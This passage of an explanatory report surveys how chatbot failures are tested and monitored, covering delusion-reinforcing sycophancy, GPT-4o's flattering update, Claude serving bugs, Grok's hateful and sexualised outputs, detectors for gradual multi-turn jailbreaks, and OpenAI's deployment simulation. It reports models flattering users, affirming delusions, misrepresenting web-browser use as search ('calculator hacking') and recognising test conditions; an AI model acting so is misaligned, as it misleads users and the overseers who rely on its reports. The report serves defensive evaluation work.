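The same person may appear in more than one row. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can shift the figures considerably. The estimates also don't show whether chatbots cause these crises, because people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot for help.

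OpenAI tested a revised GPT-5 on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The model met the company's standard in 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and in 97% of those about emotional reliance, up from 50%. The company also reported reliability above 95% in longer conversations. That figure means little without a stated length, because a conversation of 40 messages could go very differently from one of 4,000.

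The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore means that OpenAI's automated grader passed nearly all of the model's replies, though two clinicians might disagree about roughly one in four. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. These additions matter more than the scores because they let the company notice if a later model does worse.

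### Tests that last many messages

Static benchmarks miss this kind of harm, as Vaccaro and colleagues also note, so researchers have turned to simulated conversations. The simulations differ mainly in length and in how the simulated user behaves.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios in which a user's delusion deepens over 12 messages. In some scenarios the user states the delusion openly, and in others only hints at it. The researchers scored each reply for whether it confirmed the delusion, helped the user do something harmful or suggested seeking help. On a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it), the average was 0.91. The models suggested seeking help in about 37% of the replies where it would have been appropriate, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when the user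 only hinted at the delusion. These were 2025 models, so the scores may not apply to current ones, but the weakness with hints is directly relevant to the woman with the bins, who never says anything that sounds like a symptom.

Scripted messages make the models easy to compare, but the simulated user can't react when a chatbot challenges the delusion. Spiral-Bench, a 2025 test by the developer Sam Paech, instead has a language model play a trusting and suggestible user for 20 turns. A second model marks the chatbot's replies for protective behaviour, such as pushing back or calming the user down, and for risky behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion. In early results, GPT-5 scored far better than GPT-4o. The simulated user can take the conversation in directions the designer didn't plan, which is realistic but means that two chatbots never face quite the same conversation.

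VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk, has the best evidence that its scores match clinical judgement, but its automated judges were less reliable on the most dangerous conversations.

Twelve or twenty turns is very short compared with months of daily use. One reason for such short tests is cost. A model rereads the conversation before each reply, so if every exchange adds w words, the total it reads over n exchanges is:

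words read = w × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

The model processes the whole conversation again for each reply. At 200 words per exchange, a 20-exchange test therefore requires it to process 42,000 words, and a 1,000-exchange test about 100 million, almost 2,400 times as many for a conversation 50 times as long. Reusing stored calculations reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. Testers could also load a long conversation, either an existing one with the user's consent or an invented one, and test only the next few replies. They could then ask the same question at the fifth, fiftieth and five-hundredth exchange and measure how much less cautious the chatbot has become.

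### How a running-state detector works

A detector for live conversations has to remember what came before. Mishra and colleagues describe one that updates a risk score after every exchange:

1. At the start, the software converts the user's stated purpose into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. After each exchange, it converts a summary of the conversation in the same way and measures how far the topic has drifted. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction.
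3. It updates a record of what the chatbot has revealed about people, organisations and places, and gives more weight to sensitive facts.
4. It notes whether the chatbot refused or hedged, and checks whether refusals have become rarer over recent exchanges.
5. It puts the three signals on a common scale and combines them into one score.
6. If the score passes a threshold, the service can ask what the user wants, switch to a stricter model or end the conversation. Otherwise it keeps the record and waits for the next exchange.

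With the default weights, the score is:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × decline in refusals

Suppose the three signals are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.39, just below the default warning level of 0.45. If drift then rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and disclosure from 0.2 to 0.3, the score reaches 0.47 and the service issues a warning, although the last exchange changed little.

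The fixed formula performed poorly, so Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net. It takes the three signals and five others, such as reply length, and carries a memory from one exchange to the next. They trained it on machine-generated conversations of eight user messages each and tested it on a separate set, which they describe as human-authored.

They report the results as AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for automated graders. Here it is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

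| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | The whole transcript at once | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | Running signals | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | The whole transcript at once | 0.997 |

An ordinary guard model that reads the full transcript therefore scores highest. CRA-Net is attractive because it is small and can raise a warning during the conversation.

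### What the human-written test contained

The test set has 972 conversations (750 attacks and 222 ordinary chats), each with three user messages. Matching the lengths was a sensible precaution because, in the larger collection that supplied the attacks, every gradual attack had three user messages and every other conversation had one. A program that only counted messages would have scored a perfect 1 on that collection.

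However, GPT-4 wrote most of the attacks. They come from a dataset that Yu, Li and colleagues built from single harmful prompts (*CoSafe*, 2024). GPT-4 expanded each prompt into a short dialogue whose last question refers to the harmful subject indirectly, for example as "this condition". The researchers stepped in by hand only when a prompt triggered GPT-4's safeguards. They inspected 50 of the finished dialogues and found that three had drifted from the original meaning or lost some of their force.

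The ordinary chats, by contrast, came from real users, so differences in style or subject could explain part of the separation between the two groups. The attacks also put the harmful request in the final message, so the test measures how well a detector identifies a disguised question, not a relationship that has slowly become harmful.

Good ranking also doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch most attacks. CRA-Net's AUROC of 0.919 on the machine-generated conversations means that attacks usually scored higher than ordinary chats. But at the threshold chosen in advance, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, or about 155 of 750, and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. To catch 90% of the attacks, an operator would have to lower the threshold until 16% of ordinary chats were also flagged.

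The paper reports that Qwen3Guard would have to flag every ordinary chat to catch 90% of the attacks. That can't be true if its AUROC is 0.997, because a detector that caught fewer than 90% of attacks at every setting that spared some ordinary chats could not have an AUROC above 0.95. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and an operator would need to measure both again before relying on the model.

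CRA-Net also performed poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four attack types and tested it on a fifth, its average AUROC was 0.628.

The signals target users who assemble forbidden instructions piece by piece or wear down a chatbot's refusals, and they suit some other kinds of cumulative harm less well. The woman with the bins stays on one subject, so drift is low. The chatbot never refuses her anything, so there is no decline in refusals to detect, and it discloses no secrets. A detector for her situation would need different signals, such as how often she returns to the same worry, whether the chatbot still offers other explanations and whether she mentions fewer people in her life. It would also have to remember earlier sessions, because she may start a new chat every morning.

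### Where concern should begin

Even with better signals, somebody has to decide when attachment becomes harmful. A widower who chats for an hour every evening may be lonely, content or both. An hour of chatting could replace television or time with a spouse, and the transcript may not show which. Experts can agree more easily on whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe than on whether 300 pleasant conversations were too many.

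Ignoring the pattern may leave someone isolated, but the distress of Replika users after their companions changed suggests that abruptly ending the conversation could hurt a person who has come to depend on it. As with message filters, the system can set a lower score threshold for a mild response, such as a gentle question about friends or sleep, than for a drastic one.

Privacy concerns limit what a detector can store. A detector that follows users for months builds a record of their fears, relationships and health, which is dangerous if it leaks. An operator could store a few numbers from each session instead of the text, but then a reviewer couldn't check whether an alarm was justified. Human review also raises objections. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting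 "strangers" at other companies read millions of conversations without consent.

### Harm, benefit and the missing comparison

Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 of 700 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A count of users who died therefore cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk. In a particular case, though, the content of the conversation may be strong evidence that the chatbot contributed.

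Experiments can help show whether heavy chatbot use causes harm if researchers randomise how much people use the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it used text or voice, but participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use may have made people lonelier or lonelier people may have used it more.

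A company could randomly assign a promising safeguard to some of its users, although it would be unethical to randomly assign people to a harmful chatbot. It might give half of its heavy users an occasional prompt to contact a friend, then compare how the two groups are doing three months later. The trial would measure whether the safeguard helps, which matters more to an operator than who was to blame for past harm.

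Some people also benefit from long conversations. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for mental-health treatment, in a randomised trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the group given the chatbot than in the group on a waiting list. The researchers had designed Therabot for this purpose and monitored its messages, so the result does not carry over to a general assistant or a romantic companion. The trial also did not compare the chatbot with support from an attentive person. Still, a safeguard that cut off every emotional conversation after 20 messages would prevent help as well as harm, and an operator that counted only the harm prevented would miss the lost help.

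## Release testing and failures introduced by updates

An update can break a working safeguard, and updates are frequent. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major changes in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Release tests check each new version for regressions before it reaches most users.

### The steps of a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first four steps below. The last two are standard practice for online software.

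1. In offline evaluation, the team runs the new version on stored prompts and grades the replies, for example on mathematics, coding and personality.
2. Experts chat with the new version and judge whether its replies seem right. OpenAI staff call these spot checks "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations look for harmful replies. In early 2025, the ones that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users. The company used its tests for false information and deception more to track progress.
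4. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' ratings, preferences and usage.
5. In a gradual rollout, the company moves more and more users to the new version and watches for trouble. Engineers often call the first small group a canary.
6. If trouble appears, the company can roll back the update by restoring an earlier version.

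An A/B test covers real situations, but it can only detect problems that affect what the company measures. If users give flattering replies a thumbs up, flattery will look like an improvement in the test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

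The offline tests generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. The A/B results also looked good. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of one candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

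According to a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team said that the HH update felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI launched HH anyway and later explained that it had relied on positive signals from users who had tried the update.

Other users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more dangerous replies, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

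Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from March that was also too flattering. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a company compares each version only with the one before it, it can miss a fault that grows slowly over several updates.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

The offline tests did not meet the first condition for detection, sampling. OpenAI later said they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behaviour. The A/B test exposed real users to the flattering version, but it did not meet the second condition, recognition, because it counted approval and frequent use in that version's favour. Users' ratings had also helped to train the model, so the test shared a bias with the training. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely but still favoured the flattering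 version.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts recognised the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company's experts had identified the fault before launch, and only the third condition, action, was missing. In both accounts, managers gave good numbers more weight than the experts' impressions.

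### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it would release some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes.

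OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the graders used in training and testing miss the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds they detect.

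OpenAI also began publishing comparisons for smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the 3 October 2025 version with the 15 August version.

Outsiders can't tell whether a bad test result would now stop a launch. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged any independent check of its fixes, and asked what score a version needed for release. The GPT-5 system card reports sycophancy scores but gives no minimum score for release.

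A later, mostly harmless fault also got past the tests. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that mentions of the creatures increased further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that no test score fell, and traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. A sycophancy test added after a sycophancy failure will not catch a habit that nobody has thought to test for.

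### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The bugs made the models' replies worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the service sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. After a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

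The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply. The third emerged when engineers removed a workaround they had used since December 2024 for an older fault. They thought they had fixed the fault's cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

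Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. Its evaluations missed the decline in Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and can still answer correctly. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like normal variation. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

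Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

### How a small fault disappears in an average

The routing fault would have been hard to find with an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 30% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, average accuracy falls by 0.8% of the 50-point difference, or 0.4 points. In a test of 1,000 questions, that adds about four wrong answers to the usual 200.

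The usual number also varies by chance. For a test with n questions and accuracy p, the standard error, a measure of that variation, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 points

That is about 13 questions, so nobody would notice four more errors. To detect a drop of size d between two versions, each version needs to answer about this many questions:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

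The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| Requests affected | Fall in average accuracy | Questions needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4 points | About 157,000 |
| 16% | 8 points | About 400 |

A fairly small test could therefore have caught the fault in its worst hour, but only if its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. A test of any size would have missed the fault at either rate if it sent every question straight to a correctly configured server.

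Testing each type of server separately would need far fewer questions. In this example, accuracy on the wrong servers falls by the full 50 points, which a few dozen questions would reveal. But testers have to know which differences matter. Anthropic's third bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

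Another method is to give both versions of a model the same questions and count only the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *When LLMs get significantly worse* for checking whether a faster or cheaper version has become less accurate. If it hasn't, the two kinds of change should be about equally common.

In one test, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model that stored some numbers less precisely scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original on 25,282 questions. The reported percentages imply that about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. A difference this large between the two counts would almost never occur by chance.

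When both versions answer the same questions, the number needed depends on f, the share of answers whose marks change:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f ÷ d²

If 2% of the marks change, detecting a drop of 0.4 points takes about 9,800 questions instead of 157,000. That share is realistic for an unmodified model, since Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% to 2.8% of marks changed when they reran one or moved it to different hardware or software. But chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and when the researchers added a moderate amount, about 20% of the marks on one benchmark changed between runs. At that rate the test would need 98,000 questions, so the method reduces the number of questions much less unless testers can reduce the randomness.

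### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next decline at Anthropic came from changes to Claude Code, a product built around the model. Users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates live in 2026 | Findings before release |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
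| Clearing old reasoning once after an idle hour; a bug repeated this at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found |
| A limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers | 16 April to 20 April | No loss of quality found |

The tests detected the loss from the first change, but Anthropic judged that the shorter waits were worth it. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old setting. Better tests would not have helped much, because Anthropic had misjudged what users preferred.

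The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a quick test would not reproduce it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Claude kept working but increasingly lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, so users found it forgetful and repetitive.

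Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks. It ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, and one of these evaluations showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to have more staff use the exact version customers get, and to introduce changes more slowly if they might reduce quality.

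Some users had enough data to investigate for themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms closely match the causes the company found. Most chatbot users keep no such logs and can only report that the answers seem worse.

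### Old instructions in Grok

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed a configuration fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly restored old instructions. These told Grok, for example, to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok replied with more of it.

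The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, then removed the old code and published the new system prompt. No outsider has confirmed xAI's account, but it is specific and fits the chatbot's abrupt change in behaviour.

This was Grok's second such failure in two months. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised checks to stop anyone from changing its prompts without review. Members of the US Congress asked in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) whether tests before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown signs of antisemitism. If xAI's explanation is correct, even perfect tests of the 4 July version would have missed the fault, because the old instructions came back with a change on 7 July. To catch it,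 xAI would have had to rerun its tests on the complete service after that change and include hostile threads.

### Replaying past conversations

Companies with an existing chatbot can test its successor on the conversations users have already had. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

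1. A program picks messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. It keeps the conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so the company can compare its forecast with what happened.

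Simulating deployment greatly improves sampling, because the test has the same mix of subjects and conversation lengths as real use. It also makes the test hard for a model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all conventional tests.

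OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content and lying about tool use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The forecasts were most useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Among categories of prohibited content, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on.

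The simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. As with Claude's routing fault, a test with realistic questions can still give the wrong result because it runs on a different system. The method did better on GPT-5.1, the version that introduced calculator hacking. An audit of simulated conversations would have found the problem before release, although OpenAI ran that audit only afterwards.

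OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could still happen almost 5,000 times daily. The simulation also generates only one reply, so it can test how a model responds late in an existing conversation but not how a user and the new model would influence each other over the following weeks.

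The accuracy figures also depend on the graders. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so if they miss a type of failure both times, the forecast will look accurate. Replay might have missed the GPT-4o problem if nobody had set the graders to check for flattery.

Few organisations have such conversations to replay. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers can use public collections instead. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough for a rough comparison of common failures.

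OpenAI has since used the approach for agents. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

A company could also replay each conversation through both the old and new versions and have people read the two replies side by side. At two minutes per pair, 500 pairs would take one reviewer about 17 hours. With GPT-4o, even without a grader for sycophancy, a reviewer might have noticed that the new version praised bad business ideas that the old one had questioned.

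## Monitoring after release: logs, feedback and incident reports

After release, a company can monitor real conversations instead of guessing what users will ask. Failures are still hard to find, because most conversations go well and the record rarely shows what the user wanted or what happened to them afterwards.

### From a log to a new test

Suppose an airline's chatbot holds 300,000 conversations a month and gives the wrong refund rule in 30 of them.

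The service has to record the model version, the system prompt, the passages the search returned and any filter scores along with the conversation, because an investigator will need them to trace the cause of a failure.

Nobody can read 300,000 conversations, so the company takes a sample. A random thousand has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 30 failures. If 6,000 of the month's conversations concern refunds, a random thousand of those would contain about five of the failures. The company still needs a random sample of all traffic to look for failures where it doesn't expect them.

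An automated grader can then check the sampled conversations for failures that somebody has already defined. Alternatively, software can group the conversations by subject, which can reveal failures that nobody has thought of.

The company also sets alerts for changes too large to be chance. If 2% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, the airline expects 200 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 14. An alert set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 243. A fault that adds 40 complaints a day would trigger it on fewer than half of days. Over a week, the same fault would raise the total from 1,400 to 1,680, far above the weekly alert level of about 1,510, but the airline would find out only at the end of the week. Real complaints also come in bursts, so the alert levels may have to be higher.

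After an alert, somebody reads the conversations, tries to reproduce the failure and works out how many customers it affected. The airline can then correct the rule, write to the customers it misinformed and add several wordings of their question to its release tests.

Many failures never trigger an alert. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources. In 53% of them, people learned of the failure only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, one independent researcher assembled it, and one of the six failure classes is silent by definition. Failures that alerts catch early seldom become public, so the share of all failures that alerts miss is probably lower.

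### Clio and its successors

Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is the best-documented system for grouping conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
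3. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information.
5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio identified the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

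Grouping conversations can reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its message filters. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the ratings with the filters' flags for each group of conversations. The filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Because this method treats the model's ratings as correct, it can't find failures that both the model and the filters miss.

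Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio, which finds patterns, is not useful for identifying a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that a problem is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations and to enforce its rules, it turns off two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes how three outside research groups used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in spring 2026 to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch without reading the conversations. The researchers therefore tried their questions on WildChat's public conversations first, but some questions that worked there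 gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic adds in an appendix that the pilot included no data from business or API customers, so it would have missed an airline's chatbot built on Claude.

Estimates of very low rates are also uncertain. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% included requests that broke its election rules. If that share refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations. Chance alone could produce five when the expected number was anywhere from about two to twelve, so the figure would be a poor baseline for detecting a doubling.

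Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that layered protections of the kind Clio uses do not adequately protect users' private information. Google researchers have proposed a method with a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy (Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*). It limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the published result:

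P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, one conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Urania limits each conversation's effect by adding random noise to group sizes and keyword counts. A model then writes the summaries from the keywords alone.

The guarantee can hide small failures from monitoring. Urania drops groups that look too small after the noise is added, so a failure that affects 20 people could disappear with them. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) discusses how the protection also weakens for people who chat often. With ε at 1, the limit for ten conversations from one user is e^10, or about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. Frequent users are also the most exposed to cumulative harm.

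### What practitioners say is missing

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants, and sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with chatbot examples added.

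| Category | What it checks | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | More wrong refund answers after an update |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Requests going to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Users relying on flattering replies |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Coordinated accounts producing spam |
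| Compliance | Laws, standards and terms of use | An operator breaking its supplier's rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Many users becoming more isolated |

Participants lacked trusted guidelines on what to measure, which tools to use and what to do after an alarm. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They also described poor information sharing. Companies have few incentives to report incidents, databases use different criteria, and people who find a problem may not know where to report it.

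Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues list six challenges in that category, more than in any other, and suggest that it may be relatively under-explored. This evidence is only suggestive, because the counts depend on whom NIST invited and which papers it found. The literature search also ended in June 2025, before much of the research on emotional reliance appeared. The survey collects practitioners' views and does not test how well any monitoring method works.

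### Users who don't complain

One workshop participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. If so, these surveys will probably miss failures that users don't notice.

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 1,000 customers a rude reply and another 1,000 a wrong refund rule. If 90% notice the rudeness, 5% notice the wrong rule before closing the chat, and one in twenty of those who notice leaves feedback, the airline receives 45 complaints about rudeness and two or three about refunds. A team that ranks problems by number of complaints would work on the rudeness first.

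In Ojewale and colleagues' study of students using ChatGPT, conversations with factual errors received an average rating of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.60 for conversations that went in circles, probably because some students noticed only part of the error. One student asked for 25 reputable sources, found four of them useful and still rated the conversation 4.

Jake Moffatt discovered that Air Canada's chatbot had given him a wrong answer only when he applied for the reduced fare. The staff who handled his claim saw the evidence, but a team that monitored only the chats would have missed it. An airline could search refund disputes and call-centre notes for mentions of the chatbot, or ask customers a month later whether its answer turned out to be right.

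Some users like answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution.

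In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a rating given at the time can't reflect that regret. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Even so, the finding gives a company good reason not to treat approval as evidence of safety.

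### Grok's images of real people

Other victims never use the chatbot. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

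These requests had succeeded by any measure of user satisfaction, because the users got the images they wanted. The people in the photographs had no feedback button and might not have known that the images existed. X could have looked for the problem without waiting for complaints by sampling Grok's edits of uploaded photographs and checking whether they sexualised a real person.

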